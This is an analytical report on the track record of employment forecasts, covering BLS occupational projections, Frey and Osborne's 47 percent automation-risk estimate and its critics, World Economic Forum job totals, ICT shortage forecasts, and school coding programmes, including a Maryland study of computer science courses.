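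Atalay averaged the two sets of scores and found that the average explained 6.5 percent of the variation in occupations' growth in 2010–19, about a quarter as much as the BLS projections explained. Occupations with high scores grew more slowly, but the relationship was weak. According to Anthropic, most of the jobs rated vulnerable under Blinder's approach were still growing healthily a decade later.

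Blinder had estimated how many jobs *could* move abroad, so he is not refuted by the fact that only some of them grew slowly. But that fact does show that the score was a poor guide for a student choosing a career. A firm that can send work abroad may still find it too expensive to manage from a distance, and an occupation can lose some of its work to other countries while demand for the rest grows.

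### The large misses

Wyatt's figures for 1996–2006 include many of the office jobs that computers and the internet changed most.

| Occupation | Projected, 1996–2006 | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Typists and word processors | −15.4% | −72.6% |
| Computer operators | −32.1% | −55.3% |
| Telephone operators | −47.0% | −67.2% |
| Data-entry keyers | 6.2% | −28.1% |
| File clerks | 7.4% | −20.2% |
| Travel agents | 24.0% | −28.9% |
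| Desktop publishers | 73.5% | 4.6% |
| Bank tellers | 0.8% | 11.4% |
| Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | −4.5% | −6.0% |
| Retail salespersons | 10.0% | 9.9% |

Some of these figures are less reliable than they look, because the new classification changed what counted as each job. BLS counted 8.3 million managers in 1998 and 5.9 million in 2006, and Wyatt thinks a narrower definition explains most of that drop. But no plausible redefinition could explain why the number of typists fell by nearly three quarters.

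BLS had already projected far too many typists and travel agents in 1988. When it published its 1996–2006 projections in 1997, people could already book flights online, yet it still expected the number of travel agents to grow by a quarter. BLS also expected new technology to create work for specialists in desktop publishing, much as it had expected for programmers in 1984, but the software probably became easy enough for other office workers to use.

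The projection for retail salespersons, by contrast, was almost exact. BLS expected 4,480,520 of them in 2006, and there were 4,476,942. Retail jobs kept pace with the rest of the economy until about 2013, when they made up around 7.5 percent of all employment. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) report in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* that the number of retail sales workers fell by 850,000 between 2013 and 2023, although the economy added more than 19 million jobs. Their share of employment fell to 5.7 percent.

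David Deming and his co-authors think online shopping is the likely cause of the decline in retail sales jobs. Online sales more than doubled as a share of retail sales after 2015, and output per worker in retailing rose quickly. Online shopping also created jobs for delivery drivers and warehouse workers who fill orders. According to Heppner, BLS had expected retail sales jobs to hold steady. He adds that Census data showed a decline earlier than BLS's survey did, possibly because the survey misses some small businesses and counts people with several jobs differently. If he is right, better data would have improved the BLS projection more than better foresight.

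In 2010 BLS projected that the number of telemarketers would grow by 7 percent over the decade, but it fell by almost half. Telemarketing was an obvious candidate for both offshoring and automation because it needs no face-to-face contact and much of it follows a script. In this case the offshoring scores contained useful information that BLS did not use, or did not weigh heavily enough.

Data scientists are the largest miss that Heppner found. BLS projected growth of 23 percent, and their number grew by 553 percent. He argues that early signs of the demand were visible. But federal statistics had no separate category for data scientists until the classification's 2018 revision and counted them under other titles, so part of the growth probably reflects new labels for people who already did the work. The miss still shows a weakness in BLS's method, which cannot project an occupation that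 has no category. Young people looking for the next growing field would not have found data science in the tables.

### Programmers and software developers

BLS's 2000–10 projections for software jobs were too high. They started from 2000, the peak of the business cycle. BLS expected the number of software engineers, as it then called developers, to almost double, but the number grew by about 30 percent. BLS also expected the number of programmers to grow by 16 percent, but it fell by more than a third. Deming and colleagues note that science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) jobs as a whole shrank as a share of employment between 2000 and 2012.

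For 2012–22, BLS projected that the number of programmers would grow by 8 percent and the number of developers by 22 percent. The number of programmers instead fell by more than half, and the number of developers grew by more than half. For 2014–24, BLS projected an 8 percent decline for programmers and 17 percent growth for developers. The number of programmers fell by more than 60 percent, from about 330,000 to 121,200, and the number of developers rose by about half, from 1.1 million to 1.7 million.

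The projection for programmers and developers combined was much closer. BLS's 2014 figures implied a total of about 1.6 million by 2024, and the actual total was about 1.8 million. The analysts expected software work to grow and, from 2014, expected it to shift from programmers to developers, but they greatly underestimated both changes. Most of the fall in programmer jobs came before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so AI that writes code cannot have caused it. Some of those jobs moved abroad, and some remained in the United States under the title of developer.

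BLS underestimated growth in computing jobs as a whole in every round of projections from 2006–16 to 2014–24. It projected between about an eighth and two fifths of the actual increase in their share of all employment. Growth was especially fast after 2017. STEM jobs rose from 6.5 percent of employment in 2010 to nearly 10 percent in 2024, and computer occupations accounted for about 60 percent of the increase. A student who chose software in 2012 because of BLS's projections would have done better than they suggested, unless the student had trained for the narrower job of programmer.

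### Did a calm period flatter the projections?

Deming and colleagues measured how fast the mix of American jobs had changed since 1880. For each decade, they added up the changes in each occupational group's share of employment, ignoring whether they were gains or losses. They call the total *churn*. Sales jobs, for example, fell from 10.8 to 9.1 percent of employment between 2012 and 2022, which added 1.7 points to that decade's churn.

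Churn was highest between 1940 and 1970, when farming's share of employment fell by more than 13 percentage points and clerical work grew quickly. It was lowest from 1990 to 2017, even though a widely cited 2013 prediction put 47 percent of jobs at risk from computers. *False Alarmism* (2017), an earlier report from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, also found that change in the mix of occupations was at a historic low.

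Churn is calculated in the same way as the naive share model's error. When the mix of jobs changes little, assuming no change is a good forecast, and any forecast close to it will also score well. Between the 2006–16 and 2014–24 rounds, the naive model's error rose from 15.8 to 21.1 because the mix of jobs was changing faster. BLS's error rose almost as much, from 14.5 to 19.6. BLS's projections were about as good relative to the naive model as before, but much less accurate in absolute terms, which is what matters to someone choosing a course. Revised job definitions may have added to both errors.

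The 1960s are the best evidence that BLS can make accurate projections in turbulent periods. Rosenthal found that BLS's projections for 1960–70 were its most accurate for broad groups, though they covered part of the most turbulent period on record. But that turbulence was steady, because farming's share of employment had fallen by about four percentage points in each decade since 1880. A forecaster only had to assume that the decline would continue.

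The projections have failed mostly where a trend changed direction, as in retail sales jobs. Low-paid service jobs grew rapidly in the 1990s and 2000s but stalled after 2010. STEM jobs lost share for a decade and then gained it rapidly. BLS also expected women's participation in the labour force to keep rising, from 59.3 percent in 1996 to 61.4 percent in 2006, but it peaked in 1999 and was 59.4 percent in 2006. BLS thought manufacturing employment had reached its lowest point and projected slight growth for both 1998–2008 and 2000–10. The Energy Information Administration, a federal agency that makes its own economic projections, correctly expected a decline.

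The calm therefore probably helped BLS, mainly because slow change usually produces few sudden turns. BLS's assumption that technology will advance at its historical pace "has generally proven strong", in its own words, partly because employers take time to adopt new tools. For example, Thomas Edison invented his light bulb in 1879, but in the early 1920s only half of American factory capacity ran on electricity. However, BLS could test the assumption on detailed occupations only in the decades when the mix of jobs was changing least, and it now acknowledges that AI may speed up technological progress.

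## 2013 to 2023: the prediction that 47 percent of jobs were at risk

In September 2013, late in the calm period, the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist, and Michael Osborne, a machine learning specialist, published *The Future of Employment*. Without relying on past trends, it estimated that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation.

The study spread quickly. Coelli and Borland (2019) report in *Behind the headline number* that Google Scholar listed more than 4,100 citations of it by August 2019. According to the New Statesman, President Obama's economic advisers and the Bank of England adopted its method, and an architect of Finland's basic income trial cited it. The study also reached people choosing careers. In 2015 the BBC and the study's two authors launched a web page, "Will a robot take your job?", where users could look up their own occupation,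 according to a case study in the REF, Britain's assessment of university research.

### How Frey and Osborne reached 47 percent

Since the early 2000s, economists had mostly assumed that computers could replace people only in routine tasks. Frey and Osborne argued that machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data instead of following hand-written rules, had removed that limit. They thought that, given enough data, computers could do almost any task that did not involve any of three "engineering bottlenecks": perceiving and handling objects in cluttered surroundings, creative intelligence and social intelligence.

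They expressed this as a simple model of the economy:

Q = (S + C)^(1−β) × N^β

Q is output, S is labour on tasks that computers could do, C is computer capital, and N is labour on tasks that a bottleneck keeps computers from doing. β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much N matters. Because the model adds S and C together, a computer can fully replace a worker on any task in S. As computers get cheaper in the model, employers buy more of them and workers move from S to N. The model has no mechanism for mass unemployment.

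To find out which jobs belonged in S, Frey and Osborne began with 70 occupations they felt confident about. With a group of machine learning researchers, they read each job's description in O*NET and asked whether the computer-controlled equipment of the day could do its tasks if enough data were available. They labelled an occupation 1 if they judged all its tasks automatable and 0 otherwise. The 37 occupations labelled 1 included cashiers, taxi drivers, loan officers, dishwashers and accountants, and the 33 labelled 0 included surgeons, plumbers, waiters, hairdressers and economists.

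They then described 702 occupations, covering 97 percent of American employment, by nine O*NET ratings that stood for the bottlenecks.

| Bottleneck | O*NET ratings |
|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Finger dexterity; manual dexterity; cramped work space and awkward positions |
| Creative intelligence | Originality; fine arts |
| Social intelligence | Social perceptiveness; negotiation; persuasion; assisting and caring for others |

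Most of the ratings measure the level of ability a job needs. For manual dexterity, O*NET's example of a low level is screwing in a light bulb, and its example of a high level is open-heart surgery.

Finally, they trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new ones. From the 70 hand-labelled occupations it learned which combinations of ratings went with a 1. For each of the 702 occupations it calculated a value f, which could be any number, and turned it into a probability:

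P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

An f of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and an f of about 0.85 gives 0.7, which Frey and Osborne chose as the threshold for high risk. Occupations above that threshold held 47 percent of jobs. Those between 0.3 and 0.7, including computer programmers at 0.48, held 19 percent, and those below 0.3 held 33 percent.

The researchers tested the classifier by training it on half of the 70 occupations and testing it on the other half, repeating this a hundred times with different halves. Given one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled not automatable, it scored the first higher about 89 percent of the time. This is good evidence that the researchers labelled consistently, but it doesn't show that the labels were right. A score of 0.9 therefore means roughly that an occupation resembles those the researchers thought machines could do, not that nine in ten of its workers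 will lose their jobs.

### What they said they were not predicting

Frey and Osborne estimated what share of jobs technology could automate "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". They left out wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance, all of which affect whether an employer automates. They also left out the jobs that new technology might create, and the possibility that automating some tasks would free workers for others.

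Other passages in the same paper made the estimate read like a forecast. Frey and Osborne suggested reading the probabilities as "a rough timeline", on which machines would replace the highest-scoring occupations "relatively soon". They expected a first wave to affect most workers in transport, logistics, office support and factories, followed by a pause until engineers overcame the remaining bottlenecks. Coelli and Borland think the pause was an artefact of the statistics. The formula pushes probabilities towards 0 or 1, and because about half of the 70 occupations were labelled automatable and half were not, the scores were bound to cluster at both ends.

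Frey and Osborne also found that occupations with higher pay and more graduates had lower risk scores, and concluded that low-skilled workers would need creative and social skills. This is a claim about which occupations are safer than others, unlike the 47 percent figure, and researchers can test it against the later growth of those occupations.

### Weak points in the method

The 47 percent estimate depends on the 70 labels, and Coelli and Borland found some of them hard to defend. O*NET's list of tasks for accountants and auditors includes interviewing workers, advising managers and designing record-keeping systems, yet the researchers who assigned the labels judged every task automatable. They assumed that enough data would be available, which may have misled them, because gathering the data is often part of the job. Of the 13 non-routine cognitive occupations they labelled automatable,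 12 had an average or above-average O*NET rating for getting information.

The classifier's scores also contradict part of the theory, which lists handling objects as one of three bottlenecks to automation. Under that theory, jobs that need more dexterity should have lower scores. But the average manual dexterity rating was 36 in high-risk occupations and 22 in low-risk ones, so the scores in effect left out this bottleneck.

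The total is also sensitive to the threshold. Using a slightly different count of jobs, Coelli and Borland put 48 percent of workers above 0.7, compared with 64 percent above 0.5 and 31 percent above 0.9. Maids and housekeeping cleaners, an occupation with almost 900,000 employees in 2009, scored 0.69 and so fell just below the 0.7 threshold. Nothing in the method makes 0.7 a better choice than 0.5 or 0.9, so the published estimate could as easily have been a third or two thirds of jobs.

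### Why other estimates came out at 9 to 14 percent

The best-known objection was that machines seldom take over whole occupations, only some of the tasks within them. Two people with the same job title may do quite different work. In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn used a survey by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, that asks individual workers what they do in their jobs. They estimated how those tasks related to Frey and Osborne's scores, then used the result to calculate a new score for each worker. They estimated that only 9 percent of American jobs were at high risk. The OECD used a similar approach in 2018 and estimated that 14 percent of jobs were at high risk on average across countries, and 10 percent in the United States.

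Scoring jobs one by one can lower the total. Suppose an economy has 50 clerks, whose occupation scores 0.74, and 50 nurses, whose occupation scores 0.20. A survey then finds that ten of the clerks only process forms, while the other 40 also advise customers.

| Workers | Number | Score by occupation | Score by job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks who only process forms | 10 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Clerks who also advise customers | 40 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
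| Nurses | 50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Workers above 0.7 | | 50 | 10 |

The clerks' average score is still 0.74, and the technology is the same. But the share of workers at high risk falls from 50 to 10 percent, because most clerks now score just below the threshold.

The total can also fall simply because the survey groups occupations too broadly. Suppose two equally large occupations score 0.9 and 0.3, but the survey can't distinguish between them. Workers in both get scores near the average of 0.6, and nobody counts as high risk. Coelli and Borland suspect that this explains most of the gap between 47 and 9 percent, because the survey sorts workers into only 39 groups. Frey made a similar objection, telling the New Statesman that the OECD had not published a single plot showing that differences within occupations account for its lower figure.

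This objection is strong, so the lower estimates are not clearly better measurements of the same thing. They also look less reassuring at a lower threshold. *Automation and the future of work* (Osborne and Frey, 2018), a reply to the lower estimates, cites the OECD's finding that a further 32 percent of jobs had a risk between 50 and 70 percent. The OECD therefore put 46 percent of jobs above 50 percent risk, compared with 64 percent on Frey and Osborne's scores. The comparison is rough because the OECD's figure is an average of many countries, but the gap is much smaller than the one between 14 and 47 percent at the higher threshold.

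The argument about tasks is still a good reason to expect automation to change more jobs than it eliminates, but it doesn't establish that 9 percent is the right number, or that there is a right number.

### What happened to the high-risk occupations

Coelli and Borland compared the scores with employment growth in 701 American occupations from 2013 to 2018, giving large occupations more weight. Occupations with higher scores grew more slowly. The fitted line shows growth of about 13 percent over the five years for an occupation with a score of 0, and about 6 percent for one with a score of 1.

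But the scores accounted for only 2.4 percent of the variation in job growth. Once Coelli and Borland took account of whether an occupation's work was routine or non-routine, and manual or cognitive, the remaining effect of the score was small and could easily have been chance. Routine cognitive jobs, in offices and sales, grew by about 1 percent, while the three other groups grew by 11 or 12 percent. The scores had largely reproduced this division, rating 81 percent of routine cognitive workers at high risk and 12 percent of non-routine cognitive workers. The classification, which economists already used, also explained little of the variation, about 8 percent.

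Atalay's result looks more favourable, since he found that the scores explained 18.5 percent of the variation in 2010–19 and added 8.3 points to what BLS's projections explained. The two findings are compatible because Atalay's broad categories average out much of the noise in small occupations, and he compared the scores with BLS's projections, not with measures of routine work. BLS had probably taken too little account of the decline in routine jobs.

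ITIF's *Oops*, published nine years after the original paper, made a simpler comparison between occupations' risk scores and their job growth from 2013 to 2021. The correlation was negative but modest, at −0.26, so the scores accounted for about 7 percent of the variation in job growth. ITIF also picked out two cases that contradicted the prediction. Employment of insurance underwriters, at the top of the risk ranking, grew by 16.4 percent, while employment of recreational therapists, at the bottom, fell by 8.9 percent. The correlation is better evidence than these cases, since two occupations out of several hundred can easily move against the prediction.

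In *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021), the OECD tested its own task-based scores, which it had built from Frey and Osborne's hand labels. Between 2012 and 2019, employment grew by 6 percent in the riskier half of occupations and by 18 percent in the safer half. These are averages across 21 countries that count every occupation equally, whatever its size. Job tenure also fell more in risky occupations. But food preparation assistants, who had the highest risk, were the second fastest-growing group, and employment did not grow more slowly in countries with more jobs at risk.

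*Assessing the employment impact of technological change and automation* (2020), a report from Cedefop, the European Union's agency for vocational training, covers Irish employment from 2013 to 2018. Researchers matched the occupations that Frey and Osborne had labelled by hand to 38 broad groups and followed each group's share of employment. Groups labelled automatable generally did worse than the others, but their average decline was only 2 percent, and almost 40 percent of them grew. The matching was crude, since a broad group can contain many occupations that Frey and Osborne never labelled. In 2018 the Irish government's expert group on skills had relied partly on Frey and Osborne's scores to estimate that digital technology would leave Ireland with 46,000 fewer jobs after five years than it would otherwise have. Cedefop advised against basing policy on such estimates.

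### No break in the trend

In a 2022 article for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Michael Handel took 27 occupations that writers on automation had cited as examples of jobs threatened by AI and robots, and checked whether their growth had changed after the advances of the early 2010s.

Ten of these occupations, including truck drivers, cleaners and interpreters, had been little affected by earlier computers. Their employment grew by 13.9 percent between 2008 and 2018, about twice as fast as total employment. The other 17, including cashiers, telemarketers and computer programmers, had already been affected by older software, the internet or offshoring. Their growth lagged total employment growth by 3.4 percentage points in 1999–2009 and by 3.9 points in 2008–18, though the figures for the two decades come from slightly different data. If AI had started a new wave of job losses, the gap should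 have widened much more.

Handel also calculated how unusual the feared losses would be. An occupation that loses almost half its jobs in 20 years shrinks by about a quarter each decade. The occupations that shrank this fast between 1999 and 2018 held only 9 percent of jobs in 1999. The biggest losers included data-entry keyers, telemarketers and sewing machine operators. Older technology and trade contributed more to their decline than machine learning did.

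Handel's data end in 2018, so his article is good evidence about the first wave of automation that Frey and Osborne expected, but it can't show the effects of generative AI, which writes text and computer code. In his comparison, he also treats the 47 percent as a forecast of actual job losses by 2030, as many readers had, although Frey and Osborne had ruled out that interpretation.

### The old scores beside data on AI use

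Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) compared the 2013 scores with "AI applicability" scores from a team at Microsoft in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. The Microsoft team had analysed 200,000 conversations with the company's Copilot assistant in 2024 to see which work activities AI could help with or perform. Broady and colleagues matched 70 occupations to both sets of scores and followed their employment from 2019 to 2024.

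Employment fell by an average of 3 percent in occupations with high risk scores in 2013 and 6 percent in those with medium scores, and rose by 8 percent in those with low scores. Fashion models, whose employment rose by 131 percent, strongly affect the high-risk average. Without them, the average fall would be about 6 percent, the same as for the medium-risk group.

AI applicability had the opposite relationship with employment. Total employment grew by 4 percent in the occupations where AI was most applicable and fell by about 1 percent where it was least applicable. This is weak evidence that AI was creating jobs, because the pandemic dominates the early part of the period and generative AI became widely available only at the end. Employment in the occupations where AI was most applicable fell slightly in 2024.

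The comparison shows most clearly how far the two measures disagree about which jobs technology can affect.

| Occupation | 2013 risk score | AI applicability score | Change in employment, 2019–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 0.99 | 0.40 | −51% |
| Industrial truck operators | 0.93 | 0.01 | +28% |
| Roofers | 0.90 | 0.01 | +5% |
| Customer service representatives | 0.55 | 0.44 | −7% |
| Interpreters and translators | 0.38 | 0.49 | −9% |
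| Writers and authors | 0.04 | 0.45 | +4% |

After Frey and Osborne described forklifts as "imminently automatable", the number of people driving industrial trucks rose by more than a quarter. They gave writers one of the lowest automation risk scores because writing needs originality, but writing became one of the activities that AI helps with most.

The 70 occupations are a poor sample of the whole economy because Broady and colleagues drew them only from the 40 highest and 40 lowest on AI applicability. Their averages also give small and large occupations equal weight. The figures are consistent with the earlier tests but add little support.

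### The ranking and the total

In every test, occupations that Frey and Osborne or the OECD rated as being at higher risk of automation tended to grow more slowly. A student in 2013 who avoided the occupations with the highest risk scores would on average have ended up in a faster-growing field, but avoiding routine office work would have worked about as well. The scores were close to useless for predicting growth in any single occupation, because most of the variation in growth was unrelated to them.

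The 47 percent estimate did not match what happened. Between 2013 and 2018, employment in the high-risk occupations grew by about 7 percent. ITIF counted 16 million more American jobs in 2022 than in 2013, with unemployment at 3.7 percent. Frey and Osborne's "decade or two" runs until 2033, so large losses could still come. They would confirm the 2013 estimate only if they fell on the occupations it ranked as most at risk, and many of those, such as roofers and dishwashers, are jobs that chatbots cannot do.

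Frey has defended the estimate as "the most methodologically solid prediction out there". He told the New Statesman that people had misunderstood it, because a job at high risk of automation will not necessarily be automated. Whether employers automate also depends on how much they want to and on politics. The distinction is fair, and the 2013 paper makes it. But employment figures cannot test the estimate, so governments and journalists should not have relied on it as much as they did.

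A decade later, Frey and Osborne reappraised the bottlenecks to automation in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's summary, they found that generative AI had widened the scope of automation, and that remote jobs were more likely to be automated, while skill in dealing with people face to face would become more valuable. They expected firms to keep a person checking AI's work because the systems made things up. They also thought AI would make many jobs easier for less skilled people, so creative workers might face more competition and lower pay.

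In September 2023 Frey still considered originality a barrier, telling Fortune that the technology suited "sequels rather than breakthroughs". Three years later, Broady and colleagues think that AI has overcome most of the earlier doubts about machine creativity. Their evidence includes an experiment in which people rated ChatGPT's jokes as funny as, or funnier than, jokes by humans. The 2013 scores therefore greatly overstate two of the three barriers they depend on, creative and social intelligence. Careers advice that still uses those scores is out of date, however accurate they were up to 2019.

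### The World Economic Forum's job totals

The World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting, has published forecasts that look easier to check because they have dates. For its *Future of Jobs Report 2018*, it surveyed 313 large companies with about 15 million employees. The companies expected to cut 0.98 million jobs and create 1.74 million by 2022. The Forum scaled these answers up to large firms around the world and estimated that machines could displace 75 million jobs while 133 million new ones emerged. In its 2020 report, it estimated that 85 million jobs could be displaced and 97 million created across 26 economies by 2025.

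Both target years have passed, but nobody can properly score either forecast. Statistical agencies count how many people work in an occupation, but they don't record how many jobs machines eliminated or created. The forecast net gains, 58 million jobs in the first report and 12 million in the second, can't be checked either, because they cover only large employers and no agency publishes a matching worldwide count. Even with such a count, the pandemic would have swamped the effect of technology on employment in 2020 and 2021.

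Nor did the Forum's later reports follow up the same companies. They surveyed a new set about the next five years.

The reports' lists of growing and shrinking roles are easier to check against national statistics. Both reports listed data-entry clerks as declining and data analysts as in demand. But American employers had already cut two thirds of their data-entry jobs between 1999 and 2018, so the Forum was mostly extending an obvious trend.

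## 2012 to 2024: shortage forecasts and the push to teach every child to code

While Frey and Osborne's 47 percent estimate drew attention to jobs that machines might take, other forecasts predicted a shortage of computing workers. Campaigners in the United States said that by 2020 there would be a million more computing jobs than students trained to do them. The European Commission expected hundreds of thousands of vacancies in information and communication technology (ICT). Campaigners and governments used these forecasts to argue for teaching programming in schools.

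### The missing million

Code.org, a non-profit that campaigns for computer science in schools, popularised the American claim of a shortage in 2013. Guzdial, in *Closing the Computing Labor Shortage with Computing in Schools*, summarised the claim as 1.4 million jobs over ten years and only 400,000 graduates to fill them, and added that some experts doubted there was a shortage.

The 1.4 million figure came from BLS's projections for 2010–20. NCWIT, a group that promotes women's participation in computing, correctly described it as the number of job *openings* over the decade, including jobs that people leave. But it was often repeated as the number of new jobs, for instance in an article by the NEA, the largest American teachers' union. The difference was large, since growth accounted for more than half of the projected openings in computing and mathematics for 2012–22 and replacement for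 the rest, according to Google Research's *The Computer Science Pipeline and Diversity*.

Comparing openings with graduates is reasonable, because newcomers fill both kinds of post. The estimate of 400,000 graduates was weaker, because it assumed that students would keep choosing computing "at current rates", as Deseret News put it, or about 40,000 a year for ten years. The number of computing graduates had reached a low in 2009, so the forecast extended the low numbers of a slump across a whole decade.

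NCWIT published at least three versions of the comparison.

| Target year | Projected openings | Share that US computing graduates could fill |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1.4 million | barely 60% |
| 2020 | 1.4 million | 32% |
| 2022 | 1.2 million | 39% |

The share nearly halved between the first version, in NCWIT's *Did You Know?*, and the second, although the number of openings barely changed. NCWIT probably changed which degrees or years it counted. If so, the size of the gap depended as much on that choice as on the labour market.

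All three versions also left out everyone who enters computing without a computing degree. A British study from 2001 found that only 40 percent of graduates in ICT jobs had studied mathematics or computing, while 21 percent had studied engineering or technology, 11 percent physical sciences and 9 percent business. If the same had been true of American entrants, the 400,000 computing graduates would have been 40 percent of a million newcomers, and the gap would have been 400,000 instead of a million. Some computing jobs need no bachelor's degree, as the National Academies' *Assessing and Responding to the Growth of Computer Science Undergraduate Enrollments* (2018) points out. Immigrants and adults who retrained at bootcamps filled other jobs.

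Nobody counts a ten-year shortfall, so the forecast can only be checked indirectly. By 2022 Code.org itself counted 90,000 new computer science graduates a year, more than twice the number implied by the forecast's assumption that students would keep to current rates. Employers also created more computing jobs than BLS had projected and found people to do them. Hadi Partovi, Code.org's co-founder, said in written testimony to a congressional committee that employers had 580,000 computing jobs open in December 2013. In 2022 Code.org's figure was a little over 450,000. These figures come from online adverts, which are a rough measure, but a growing shortage should have pushed the number up.

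The claim persisted nonetheless. Constantinescu (2016), in *Computer Science*, reported that ITIF, the think tank that later criticised Frey and Osborne, had used Code.org's data to project a shortfall of a million qualified graduates by 2020.

### Europe's vacancy forecasts

In March 2013 the European Commission (2013) launched a "Grand Coalition for Digital Jobs" to address up to 900,000 ICT vacancies that it expected by 2015. A 2009 estimate had put the 2015 shortage at 700,000, according to Hazenberg's *‘Grand Coalition’ must fill the gap of 900,000 ICT vacancies* (2013). CIO's *EU faces IT staff shortfall of 825,000, redoubles training* later reported 900,000 as a forecast for 2020 rather than 2015, and said the Commission had since lowered it to 825,000.

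In *e-Skills in Europe*, Hüsing, Korte and Dashja (2015) give the most detailed account of how such numbers came about. They worked at empirica, a German research firm that advised the Commission on digital skills.

| Source | Year | ICT vacancies |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate made in 2009 | 2015 | 700,000 |
| European Commission, 2013 | 2015 | up to 900,000 |
| empirica, 2013 | 2015 | 510,000 |
| *empirica's estimate from job adverts, October 2015* | *2015* | *373,000* |
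| European Commission, revised | 2020 | 825,000 |
| empirica, November 2015 | 2020 | 756,000 |

Hüsing and colleagues forecast demand for 2020 by extending past growth from the 7.5 million people who worked in ICT in 2014, adjusting for expected economic growth and technology spending. They estimated that employers would want to fill 8.96 million jobs. To forecast supply, they added new entrants to the existing workforce and subtracted people who would retire or leave. They assumed that every computing graduate would take an ICT job, capped entrants with other degrees at 10 percent of each year's graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (20 percent in Italy), and left out immigration from outside the EU. Supply came to 8.2 million filled jobs. The forecast shortage is the difference between the two totals.

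Hüsing and colleagues acknowledged that this was a "demand potential", the number of extra people employers would hire at current wages if those people were available. They wrote that in practice, vacancies left unfilled year after year disappear because firms raise pay, send work abroad or drop projects. They also added up the shortages in some countries without subtracting surpluses in others, though they allowed for some migration within the EU.

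Their 2013 forecast overestimated vacancies in 2015 by 137,000. The comparison is imperfect, since they had switched from surveying managers to counting online adverts in five countries and applying the result to the rest of the EU. But they had also underestimated employment by 173,000 jobs. They concluded that more people without computing degrees must have moved into ICT than they had allowed for. In some recent years, new jobs had outnumbered computing graduates by more than two to one. They raised the allowance for 2020 but kept it well below that ratio.

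By 2020 employment had far outgrown the forecast. Delano, citing the EU's statistical office, Eurostat, gives about 9 million ICT specialists in 2021, and The Brussels Times' *ICT workforce hits 10 million in EU, growth slows sharply in 2025* gives growth of 5.7 percent that year. Together these figures imply about 8.5 million in 2020. That total excludes Britain, which had left the EU and had 1.6 million ICT specialists in 2016, according to Eurostat. With Britain included, the total was around 10 million, more than the 8.96 million that employers were forecast to want but be unable to find. Eurostat's definition is slightly broader than empirica's, but in 2014 the two counts differed by only about 6 percent.

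Employers did have trouble hiring. In 2014 almost 40 percent of firms that tried to recruit ICT specialists had posts that were hard to fill, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EUROSTAT*. The share was 41 percent in 2016, and Eurofound, an EU research agency, puts it at 57 percent in 2024. The forecasters were right that demand was strong but wrong to treat the supply of workers as nearly fixed. A student or minister who read "756,000 vacancies" would have had no reason to suspect that those jobs might never exist.

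### Coding in schools

Code.org's best-known programme is the Hour of Code, a one-hour introduction to programming that it launched in December 2013. In its notes, *Code.org Infographic Source Data*, the organisation puts participation at "many tens of millions" of students, but warns that the tally is inexact because it counts some children twice and misses others. An hour is too short to teach anyone to program, so the total shows the campaign's reach but little about what children learned.

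In January 2016 President Obama announced Computer Science for All, a plan to give every American student the chance to learn the subject. *Women fill 18 percent of computer science jobs* (The Prospector, 2016) reported that Google officials were still citing the 1.4 million jobs and the 32 percent days later. Congress did not provide the $4 billion Obama requested for the states, but many states acted anyway. The number of states requiring all high schools to offer computer science rose from four in 2017 to thirty in 2023, and eight of them required it for graduation. The share of public high schools offering a course rose from 35 percent in 2017–18 to 60 percent in 2024. A high school course counts only if it includes at least 20 hours of programming.

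Schools struggled to find computer science teachers. Code.org's notes show that American teacher-training programmes prepared only 406 between 2013–14 and 2018–19, fewer than 70 a year. Many schools gave the subject to mathematics teachers. People who can program well can usually earn more outside teaching, so the demand for programmers that justified the policy also made it harder to carry out.

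England went further and made the subject compulsory. In September 2014 it replaced ICT lessons, which had mostly taught pupils to use office software, with a computing curriculum that has children write simple programs from age five. Entries for the computer science exam that pupils take at 16 rose from about 17,000 across the UK in 2014 to about 80,000 in 2019, but only about a fifth of the candidates were girls. The government also withdrew the older ICT exam, which had attracted more pupils, so fewer teenagers left school with any computing qualification.

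Other governments set round-number targets. In 2017 Dubai launched One Million Arab Coders, which offered free online courses, and by 2022 its organisers reported more than a million participants. As with the Hour of Code, that is the number of people who took part, and the number who learned to program may be much smaller.

### The Maryland study

The best evidence on how school courses affected students comes from Maryland. *Computer Science for All* (Liu, Conrad and Blazar, 2024) uses state records that follow people from school through college and into work.

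Students who choose computer science differ from those who don't, so comparing the two groups would be misleading. Liu and colleagues instead used the fact that schools introduced courses in different years. If a school first offered one in 2015, students who started there in 2009 to 2011 had already left, while those who started in 2012 to 2015 were still enrolled and could take a course they had not expected when they joined. The researchers compared the difference between these groups with the difference over the same years in schools that had not yet added a course. They excluded students who started later, since some might have picked the school for its course.

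In the sample used for first-year college subjects, offering a course led about 62 more students in every 1,000 to take one, and about 6 more in every 1,000 to choose computer science as their main subject in their first year of college. If the course affected only the students who took it, those 6 came from the 62, so taking a course raised the chance of choosing computer science by about 10 percentage points. By the same calculation, it raised the chance of completing a computer science degree within four years by 5.5 points. Without a course, fewer than 2 percent of students started the subject and 0.4 percent finished a degree in it on time.

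Most of the students took only one course. The courses changed what students studied but had no clear effect on how many finished high school, went to college or earned a degree of any kind.

The effects varied between groups. In the table, figures in brackets could easily be due to chance.

| Group | Extra students taking a course, per 100 | Effect of taking it on computer science degrees (points) | Effect of the school offering it on earnings at 24 |
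|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 6.2 | +5.5 | +8% |
| Girls | 5.0 | (+4.8) | +10% |
| Boys | 7.3 | +5.7 | (+6%) |
| Poorer students | 5.3 | +7.8 | +14% |
| Better-off students | 6.4 | (+2.3) | (−1%) |
| Black students | 6.2 | +7.1 | +12% |
| White students | 5.8 | +5.6 | (+1%) |
| Hispanic students | 3.9 | (+5.3) | (−10%) |

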